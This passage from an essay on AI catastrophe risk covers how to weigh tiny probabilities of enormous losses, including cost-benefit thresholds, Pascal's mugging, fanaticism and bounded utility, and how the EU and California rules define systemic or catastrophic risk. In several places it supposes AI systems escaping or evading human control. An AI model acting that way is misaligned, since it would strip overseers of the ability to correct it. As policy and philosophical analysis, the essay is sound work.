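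Most of the package also has little to do with AI. The largest costs are for pandemic preparation, including a network to detect new germs in wastewater, while AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. By the same calculation, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% over the decade, that means removing about 1/650 of the risk. This seems plausible, but nobody has measured how much the spending would reduce the risk.

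Compared with the main version of Jones's model, the whole package is about 20 times as effective per dollar. That difference matters more than the exact value assigned to a life.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of all the people who might live in the future. Some philosophers think it would be an overwhelming loss if those people never existed, but a government that accepted this would have to impose extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would reject this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires smaller sacrifices, and still supports spending more to reduce the risk than governments do now.

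### Repeated risks and irreversible losses

A 1% yearly risk of catastrophe compounds to about 39% over 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A safeguard that cuts the yearly risk by half a percentage point lowers the 50-year risk to about 22%, a reduction of about 17 percentage points, if it keeps working.

The yearly risk from AI may not be constant. The danger could be concentrated in the few years when companies first build systems that can defeat human control, and fall once people know how to build them safely. In that case, going slowly could increase the total risk by keeping people in the dangerous period for longer. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who find that faster growth may sometimes be safer for this reason. This depends on whether the danger comes from the passage of time or from each new, more powerful system.

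Irreversibility matters even for a risk that people face only once. Nobody could learn from extinction afterward, so it is worth spending resources to find out more before taking an irreversible step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI system would bring $6 trillion in benefits. It is equally likely to be safe or to have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, a loss of $8 quadrillion. A year of study would show which is true, but would reduce the benefits by $1 trillion.

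| Choice | If the system is safe | If it is dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it now | Gain $6 trillion | Expected loss of $2 trillion | Gain $2 trillion |
| Study it first | Gain $5 trillion | No gain or loss, since nobody releases it | Gain $2.5 trillion |

Releasing the system now has a higher expected value than never releasing it, but waiting a year to study it first is better still. The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what people would learn. If they learned nothing and released the system anyway, they would have spent $1 trillion to take the same gamble a year later. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore say what people will do with the time.

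### The precautionary principle

Bengio and colleagues rely on a different rule, the *precautionary principle*, which is broadly that people should guard against serious harm before science has established it. They argue that the principle applies to advanced AI because the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They cite precedents in research that makes germs more dangerous and in geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate. They say caution with AI means evaluating the risks first and avoiding experiments that could be catastrophic.

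The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

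Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. A regulator who blocks a new drug until its maker proves it safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease, so the principle forbids both approving the drug and blocking it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they notice losses more than missed gains, and they trust nature more than technology.

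The same problem applies to AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about six million more deaths. By a simple count of lives, the delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points to be worthwhile. In earlier work, Jones found that relatively large risks from AI could be worth taking if the technology made people live longer. A pause could also help a less careful company or country catch up. In the break-even rule, *C* should therefore include forgone benefits and any new dangers that the measure creates, as well as money.

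But Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can make sense, and compares it to insurance. The paralysis he describes arises only if all risks count equally. When one option risks a delay and another risks extinction, a person can compare how large, how likely and how reversible the losses are. That comparison is closer to cost-benefit analysis than to the strong version of the precautionary principle, though the Rio version allows it.

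Bengio and colleagues try to avoid much of the trade-off. They propose building AI systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals of their own, in the hope of keeping many of the benefits, such as faster medical research, at much less risk. If this works, caution will mean giving up fewer benefits than Sunstein's argument suggests. They admit that their proposal still has risks, since someone could turn such a system into an agent.

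Expected loss can't be calculated when people can describe the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, and *‘We simply do not know’* considers AI catastrophe as a possible case. One response is the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But maximin might not favor caution, because the worst outcome of stopping AI could also be terrible, such as a pandemic that AI would have helped to end. Bengio and colleagues think people do know something about the probabilities, since they also cite surveys in which many researchers give a probability above 10%. If those estimates are right, expected loss is enough to justify concern.

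### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price criticizes urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In a passage quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, it compared such talk to a magician's trick that distracts from the real issues. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a group of ethicists led by Nancy Jecker objected that the talk also distracts from AI's benefits.

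One objection to the premise about cost is that even an inexpensive safety measure could mean giving up a lot if it takes the place of work on surveillance, fraud or biased decisions. Richards and colleagues make this case in the most detail. Governments can pass only so many laws, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about.

The best evidence on whether attention to catastrophe distracts from AI's immediate harms concerns the public. In three experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), headlines about catastrophe did not consistently make people less worried about those harms.

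One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't crowd out other worries. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a year of heavy news coverage, and they don't measure what legislators and funders do. A legislator could worry equally about both kinds of harm but have time for only one bill.

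Richards and colleagues claim that attention to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but not the other way around. It's hard to see why the effect would run in only one direction. If attention is limited, a legislature that spends a whole session on deepfakes also has less time for loss of control. The right priority depends on how much each extra hour or dollar would achieve, and that could favor either side.

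The two kinds of work overlap. Richards and colleagues support research on detecting manipulative AI systems, which would help with both, and they expect wide agreement that autonomous AI should have no role in commanding nuclear weapons. But the aims sometimes conflict. Limits on publishing AI models might hinder the spread of dangerous systems, but could also strengthen monopolies and make AI less transparent.

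People who worry about extinction also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, extinction is a less effective subject for a public campaign than these closer harms, though it could still deserve research.

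### Attention, research and restriction

Richards and colleagues ask why people who take AI extinction seriously don't want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centers. They suspect that most researchers, at some level, consider the danger remote. But a person can think that a risk justifies one response and not another. The break-even rule gives each measure its own bar. The costs below are invented, and extinction is again a loss of $8 quadrillion:

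| Measure | Cost | Reduction in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly survey of experts | $1 million | 1 in 8 billion |
| A large safety research program | $10 billion | 1 in 800,000 |
| A one-year pause in developing advanced AI | $1 trillion | 1 in 8,000 |
| A permanent ban | $100 trillion | 1 in 80 |

The survey is worth running even if it almost certainly changes nothing. To be justified, the ban has to lower the probability of extinction by at least 1.25 percentage points, so nobody who puts the total risk at 1% could support it on these figures. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could support it only if they expected it to work. A ban that careful companies obeyed and reckless ones ignored might reduce the risk very little, or increase it.

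A research program also places little burden on anyone except taxpayers, while a restriction limits what people may build, sell or publish. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons that citizens can examine therefore applies much more strongly to restrictions. Some restrictions are less burdensome than others. For example, requiring a safety test before the release of the most powerful systems would affect a few large companies, and a government could repeal the rule if the tests proved useless.

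Richards and colleagues compare AI with asteroids, noting that governments spend relatively little on preventing impacts because a large one is improbable. The comparison supports the distinction between attention and costly action, since astronomers tracked 2024 YR4 even at odds far below 1%, but space agencies held off on formally planning a deflection mission. Richards and colleagues accept that some research on improbable extinction events is worthwhile, so they disagree with Price mostly about how much research is justified.

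## Whether some probabilities are too small to count

The break-even rule has no lower limit on probability. If the possible loss is large enough, the rule supports a measure that lowers the chance of disaster by one in a trillion, or by far less. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and they disagree about whether to accept it anyway or change the rule. The problem arises with any enormous gain or loss, so most of their examples don't involve AI.

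### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he is given five dollars. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the idea into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal life justifies believing in God. Bostrom's Pascal always picks the option with the highest expected value and counts every extra happy day of life equally.

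The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he has to bargain:

1. He offers to come back tomorrow with ten times the money in Pascal's wallet. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance and refuses.
2. He offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal refuses again, because he doubts that the man has that much.
3. He claims to have magic powers that can provide any number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the man would keep his promise, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶).
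4. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in return.
5. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸, or 100 days, for a price of one day. Pascal hands over his wallet.

In the second step, the larger promise was less believable, which protected Pascal. If the probability always fell as fast as the promise grew, he could refuse every offer. Yudkowsky argued that it might not fall that fast. His mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people, in a notation where each extra arrow makes a number vastly larger. With two arrows, the number is about 7.6 trillion. With three, it is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion threes high. One standard way to assign probabilities before seeing evidence is to give lower probabilities to hypotheses whose shortest descriptions are longer. An extra arrow makes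 the description only slightly longer, so the probability falls modestly while the number of victims grows enormously.

The possibility that the mugger would instead kill people *because* someone paid him cancels out his threat only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. With so many lives at stake, even the slightest difference would decide the matter. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why. He worried that someone might build an AI system that did such calculations strictly and let a threat like this override everything else.

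### A chain of attractive trades

It is surprisingly hard to find a general rule that justifies refusing the mugger. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has only a 99.9% chance of working. Then he offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on.

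| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected years of life by 9.99, and each looks worth accepting. But someone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

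Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- *Fanaticism* (they call it "recklessness") means that a tiny enough chance of a large enough outcome can outweigh any certain, modest one. More exactly, for any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance *ε* of *V* is better than *v* for certain.
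- *Timidity* means that at some point a tiny loss of probability outweighs any gain in the size of the prize, however large.
- *Non-transitivity* means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If every trade is an improvement and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, the last ticket must be better than the first, which is fanaticism. To avoid that conclusion, a person has to refuse at least one trade or deny that a series of improvements is always an improvement. But someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, and the first to the last, could trade in a circle forever and pay a small fee each time.

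Anyone who maximizes expected value and puts no limit on how good an outcome can be is a fanatic, because a probability *ε* of an outcome worth *V* beats a certain outcome worth *v* whenever *V* exceeds *v*/*ε*. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than a trillion people would outweigh saving one person for certain.

The same problem arises for losses. A fanatic about losses would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of suffering for vastly longer. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even harder to defend here, since extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

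### The case for fanaticism

In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a smaller benefit that is certain, a conclusion most people want to avoid. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria for certain or on speculative physics research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

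He agrees that this sounds wrong, but he doesn't trust the intuition. Jurors, for instance, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. He also cites the experiment by McClelland and colleagues, in which some people bid nothing for insurance. Others bid far too much, so intuitions about small probabilities seem unreliable in both directions.

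Wilkinson's main argument is that rejecting fanaticism can make a person's choices inconsistent. Someone who rejects it might prefer saving 1,000 people for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number. The same person might still give up saving one person for certain for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion. If both numbers of lives in that second choice are multiplied by 1,000, the choice is between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 trillion, and the person picks the 1,000. The preference has reversed, although the probabilities, the ratio of lives and the value of each life are unchanged.

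The person could avoid the flip by always choosing a certain benefit, however trivial, over a one-in-a-million chance of any prize. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, where no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson considers both results more absurd than fanaticism.

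But fanaticism has absurd results too. The *St. Petersburg gamble* offers a 1/2 chance of saving 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the expected number saved, so that number is infinite. Every possible result is finite, however, so a person who maximizes expected value would rank the gamble above all of its possible results, and would give up whichever one they got to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises for every form of fanaticism.

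They also argue that a fanatic has to prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to any finite reward. This makes fanaticism a poor reason to work on AI safety. If a fanatic gave up everything else to prevent human extinction, and then heard that some religious ritual had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of creating infinitely many happy lives, they would seem to have to put the ritual first.

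### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and others have since proposed specific thresholds:

| Proposed by | Ignore probabilities below about |
|---|---|
| Buffon, 18th century | 1 in 10,000 |
| Condorcet, 18th century | 1 in 100,000 |
| Borel, 20th century | 1 in 1 million |
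| Monton, 2019 | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Buffon chose his figure because it was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, which such men ignore. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people can ignore tiny probabilities because they live only once. Maximizing expected value gives the best results on average over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-quadrillion gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because huge numbers of people make moral choices and the results average out across all of them. His reply is weaker for human extinction. If a million people each help to fund the same safety research, the results don't average out, because all their contributions depend on whether the same event happens.

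Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, argues that nobody can calculate with unlimited precision. Everyone agrees that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and a usable rule has to allow a small margin of error around zero. Wilkinson answers that the new threshold would need a margin too. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. (Smith prefers a threshold that varies with the problem, and such a threshold doesn't necessarily rule out fanaticism.)

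The effect of a threshold also depends on how finely people describe the outcomes. Someone could divide a 1% chance of catastrophe into 20,000 detailed stories, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million, and ignore each one separately. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ignores only the extreme best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, so the stories count together. But it still has a sharp cutoff, near which saving one person can count as better than an almost equally probable rescue of billions.

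The philosopher Petra Kosonen objects that people who ignore small probabilities can end up paying for nothing. Suppose someone who ignores any chance below one in a million holds a ticket that becomes valid if a coin lands heads, and a valid ticket has a 1.5-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people. Before the toss, the overall chance is 0.75 in a million, so they treat the ticket as worthless and pay a dollar to exchange it for one that saves a single person if the coin lands heads. If it does land heads, the original ticket's chance rises to 1.5 in a million, which is above their threshold, so they pay another dollar to get it back and have spent two dollars to hold the ticket they started with.

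### Limiting how much an outcome can be worth

A different way to refuse the mugger is to put a ceiling on value. Economists call this *bounded utility*. For example, let the value of saving *n* lives be

*u* = *n* / (*n* + 1 billion)

Saving a billion lives has a value of 0.5, and saving any number of lives has a value of at most 1. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of saving any number of lives is therefore worth at most 10⁻¹⁶, while saving one person for certain is worth about 10⁻⁹, so someone who values lives this way would not pay the mugger.

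The threat of human extinction still matters a great deal under this formula. Saving eight billion people has a value of 0.89, so a 1% chance of saving them has a value of 0.0089, the same as saving about 9 million people for certain. Without the ceiling, that chance would be worth as much as saving 80 million. Someone could therefore reject fanaticism and still want governments to take a 1% risk of extinction seriously.

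But a ceiling makes the value of helping people depend on things that nobody can affect. If 99 billion good lives already count toward the total, the formula makes saving one more person worth a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be. Deciding whether to gamble with lives today could then require research into how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces either a version of this problem or another that he considers worse. Counting only the lives that a choice affects would make ancient Egypt irrelevant, but Beckstead and Thomas note that this has problems too.

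A ceiling doesn't even rule out all long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe a long and happy past, though an unlikely conspiracy theory holds that the records are fake and the past was horrible. If the records are accurate, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true could therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive only if the records are accurate.

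### The dismal theorem

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in climate economics. He argued that the expected harm from climate change could be infinite, even though the worst outcomes were very improbable. The result, which he called the *dismal theorem*, depends on how fast probability falls as losses grow. These figures are invented:

| Size of the loss | Probability, falling 20-fold each time | Adds to expected loss | Probability, falling 10-fold each time | Adds to expected loss |
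|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | 1% | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.05% | $5 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.0025% | $2.5 billion | 0.01% | $10 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.000125% | $1.25 billion | 0.001% | $10 billion |

If the rows continue forever, the total in the first case approaches $20 billion. In the second case every row adds another $10 billion, so the total has no limit. A distribution has a *fat tail* when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme, and a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite.

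The infinity in Weitzman's result comes from measuring losses in welfare, since losses in dollars can't exceed everything people own. Economists often assume that each further cut in consumption reduces welfare more than the last, with no limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman combined this assumption with a fat tail, which he traced to limited data. Scientists with only a few observations are unsure both of the most likely amount of warming and of how far the truth could be from it, so they can't give extreme outcomes probabilities low enough to keep the expected loss finite. He took the result as a warning that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on how it treats the worst cases, not as a reason for people to spend everything they have on the climate.

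William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how improbable the impact was, which they would not do.

Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, and any limit on the harm removes it. But the worst cases can still matter with a limit in place. If the probabilities in the table fell only 5-fold from each row to the next, the rows would add $10 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion and $80 billion, and the last row would make up more than half of the total.

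AI could kill at most everyone now alive, so the expected number of deaths among them can't be infinite. The largest disasters account for most of the expected deaths if probability falls less than tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, and smaller ones do if it falls more than tenfold. Very roughly, the Delphi and tournament estimates implied a 4-fold drop on the AI experts' figures and a 14-fold drop on the superforecasters'. Two people could therefore agree about the chance of a million deaths but disagree about whether extinction deserves most of the attention.

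### Where a 1% chance comes from

Even a 1% chance of an enormous loss can dominate an expected value calculation. *Rule high stakes in, not out* (Chappell, 2025) defends this way of reasoning. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a model on which a safety program would save one life, and gives 1% to a rival model on which it would save a million. The expected number of lives saved is about 10,001, and almost all of that comes from the rival model. So, as with argument failure, showing that the favored model is probably right is not enough. To conclude that the stakes are low, a person has to be extremely confident that the rival model is wrong.

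Chappell was writing mainly about the value of the far future, and he criticized the philosopher David Thorstad, among others. Thorstad had argued against the *time of perils* hypothesis, the idea that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. If the hypothesis is false and the risk stays high, preventing one catastrophe gains little, because another will probably follow before long. Chappell objected that even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true would make preventing extinction enormously valuable.

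Two months later, Thorstad responded in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He calls Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit". In this gambit, when someone points out that a claim is implausible and has little evidence behind it, its defender assigns it a modest-sounding probability, such as 1%, and relies on the high stakes instead of supplying evidence.

Thorstad's first objection is that the same reasoning would give a 1% probability to any story someone invents. His example is a dictator named Carol who will torture all living beings for a very long time. Nobody should give that story a probability of 1%. At most one of a set of rival stories about the future can be true, so no more than 100 of them can have a probability of 1% each. People can invent millions, so most must have a tiny probability. The strong version of the time of perils hypothesis combines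 several claims, including that the risk will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more and stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad sees no reason to give it a starting probability anywhere near 1%.

His second complaint is that each use of the gambit lowers the argument's overall probability. If an argument needs two separate claims that each have a 1% chance, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. With eight such claims it is 10⁻¹⁶, below even Monton's threshold.

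Chappell replied in a comment on the post that reasonable people start from different views about what is plausible, so Thorstad can't treat his starting point as neutral and demand that everyone else prove their case. Chappell also allows that some claims, including those of Pascal's mugger, deserve a vanishingly small probability. In *X-risk agnosticism*, he writes that someone could easily persuade him to lower his estimate of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, but that total complacency seems extreme to him.

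Chappell is right that "probably false" is not enough to dismiss a danger. But his arithmetic assumes a 1% chance that the rival model is correct, and only evidence about the model can settle whether that figure is right. If the chance is one in 10 billion instead, the expected number of lives saved in the example falls from about 10,000 to about one.

Thorstad's objection is strongest against arguments that count vast numbers of future people. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive would be extremely severe whether or not humanity has a million good years ahead of it. Whether an estimate of a few percent for loss of control deserves attention depends on the reasons behind it. Carlsmith based his on six premises and argued for each, and researchers have since observed some of the behavior that worried him. These reasons are open to dispute, but they make his estimate much more than an arbitrary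 guess.

### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against the habit of giving any unprecedented disaster a probability of at least 1% to 5%. It argues that probabilities in large systems are usually close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and with 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion.

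Its other example is a *random graph*, a set of points with links between randomly chosen pairs. The question is whether some route along the links visits every point exactly once. With a million points and an average of 10 links per point, some points will almost certainly have no links, which rules out such a route. With an average of 20, there almost certainly is one. The answer is uncertain only in a narrow range between those averages. The post suggests that history follows a similar pattern, because past scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down well before producing anything like superintelligence.

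This is a good reason not to treat 1% as a minimum for every imaginable disaster, but a poor reason to give a particular one a very low probability, because a person may not know which side of the range a system is on. Someone who thinks a graph is equally likely to have an average of 10 or 20 links should put the chance of a route at about 50%, even though a route is almost certain in one case and almost impossible in the other. Similarly, astronomers were right to give asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth, even though its orbit had already determined that it would miss. And if probabilities tend to be near 0 or 1, a catastrophe could be almost certain.

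The post anticipates this kind of reply and argues that the historical pattern is evidence, which only contrary evidence can overturn. It concedes, though, that mathematical patterns can't prove anything about real events. AI has also recently advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so it is less safe than it once was to assume an early slowdown. One reader commented that they had reached their own low estimate by adding up the probabilities of several specific ways AI could cause a disaster, such as a system being trained toward the wrong goal or a person deliberately building a destructive one. They weren't sure whether they had good arguments for each scenario or were just reluctant to give any of them a probability of zero.

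### Whether loss of control is one of these cases

Skeptics sometimes dismiss worry about AI as a form of Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post from 2015, objects to using the phrase for every argument with a low probability and huge stakes, because the original puzzle concerned probabilities that seem too small to care about at all.

By that standard, the total risk from AI is not a Pascal's mugging. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were among the most skeptical groups, and their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. That is 38 times Buffon's threshold, the highest in the table. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, which equals Buffon's threshold and is far above the others. The risk does fall below a threshold if the period is short enough. Spread evenly over the days until 2100, a 0.38% risk is about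 1 in 7.5 million per day, which Borel would ignore. This is a problem for thresholds, because someone who ignored the risk every day would ignore all of it.

The effect of one person's or one project's effort is much smaller. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the chance is proportional to the money, smaller amounts compare with the thresholds as follows:

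| Spending | Chance of averting a catastrophe | Who would ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | Buffon |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 million | Buffon, Condorcet and Borel |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | Buffon, Condorcet and Borel |
| 1 cent | 1 in 10 quadrillion | All four |

So an ordinary donor does face a very small probability, but the stakes don't have to be astronomical to make up for it. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, $1 billion spent on AI safety would save 80,000 lives on average, or one for every $12,500. That is far less than the $10 million or so at which US agencies value a life, but donors have a cheaper option. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that one charity can prevent a child's death from malaria for $3,710. Anyone who trusts Greaves and MacAskill's minimum figure and cares only about people alive today should therefore buy bed nets instead.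 If the chance is ten times their minimum, AI safety costs $1,250 per life and is the cheaper way to save lives. People who disagree about which to fund are disagreeing about cost-effectiveness, and neither position requires fanaticism.

Fanaticism becomes a concern when people include future generations in the calculation. A blogger whom Thorstad quotes starts from 10⁵² possible future people, gives that number a 0.01% chance of being right, and concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would be worth 10²⁸ lives. As in the mugger's offer, the stakes have been made large enough to offset a probability that nobody could estimate. Balfour makes the resemblance explicit in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a mugger with no magic powers asks a stranger in a pub to buy him a pint. The mugger relies only on the realistic but minute chance that an everyday act will affect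 humanity's future.

Ignoring such small chances would stop Balfour's mugger, but it can lead individuals to reject what they would accept as a group. Suppose 100,000 people each consider giving $10,000 to AI safety, and each ignores probabilities below one in a million. If each gift alone has a smaller chance than that of averting a catastrophe, none of them will give. Yet their gifts together would have had a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is above the threshold they all use. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for trying to improve the far future.

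In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) points out that it is difficult to reject such projects without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Voting is the closest comparison. One vote almost never decides an election, but many people think it is worth casting because the result affects millions. Seat belts are different because the small chances add up over a driver's lifetime. These comparisons give much more support to a donor with a one-in-10-million chance of making a difference than to one with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. Kokotajlo calls it naive to put preventing extinction ahead of everything else at odds of one in a quadrillion.

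## How laws, standards and company rules combine likelihood and severity

Governments and companies have to decide which AI systems people may sell and use, even though philosophers still disagree about how to weigh a tiny chance against a huge loss. Their rules often give a number for the severity of a harm but describe its likelihood only in words.

The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as a combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The definition doesn't require multiplying the two, which fits Kaplan and Garrick's view that risk is probability *and* consequence, but it doesn't specify another way to combine them. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed a draft, preserved by Digital Policy Alert, that also defined "significant risk", taking into account how intense the harm was, how long it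 lasted and whom it could affect. The final Act has no such definition.

Under the EU AI Act, nobody has to estimate likelihood or severity for most products, because legislators in effect judged both once for each category of use. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers of use, from prohibited to largely unregulated. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, places spam filters in the lowest tier. General-purpose models are harder to judge this way, because one customer may use a model to write poems and another may use it to run a power grid. The most capable of these models have separate rules on "systemic risk".

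### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can comply with those rules by following a code of practice, which its drafters call a voluntary tool in a statement published on Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. (Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups.) A developer that signs it has to go through five steps before putting a model on the market:

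1. List the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. Write scenarios for each risk, test the model and gather outside evidence.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The result can be a label such as "moderate", a cell in a table, or a full probability distribution.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria chosen in advance and a safety margin.
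5. If it isn't acceptable, hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and start again.

A company therefore can't leave out loss of control because it finds the idea far-fetched. But the third and fourth steps are only loosely connected. The criteria for the four listed risks must be "tiers" based on what a model can do, such as carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack alone. Companies may add risk estimates to a tier but don't have to. Suppose a developer estimates a 2% chance of losing control of a model that is still below its next tier. It has to take that estimate into account and explain why the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't set a maximum percentage.

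CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, but have to choose it before they decide whether to release a model. This should make it harder to relax the standard when a finished model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The protection is modest because a company can revise its criteria as long as it records how and why.

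The safety margin is more promising. It has to allow for tests that failed to reveal what a model could do, safeguards that people get around, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. This is close to the allowance for argument failure that Ord and colleagues recommend. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, has a numerical floor for severity. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" must meet three conditions:

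- *Likelihood*: the risk is "foreseeable and material".
- *Severity*: a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.
- *Cause*: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce such risks. The definition has no higher level of severity, so an accident that seriously injures 51 people is in the same category as human extinction. The legislature wrote that developers should take care in proportion to the scale of the risks, but only in its statement of intent. The words "single incident" also seem to exclude the gradual decline that Kasirzadeh describes, at least until some final shock.

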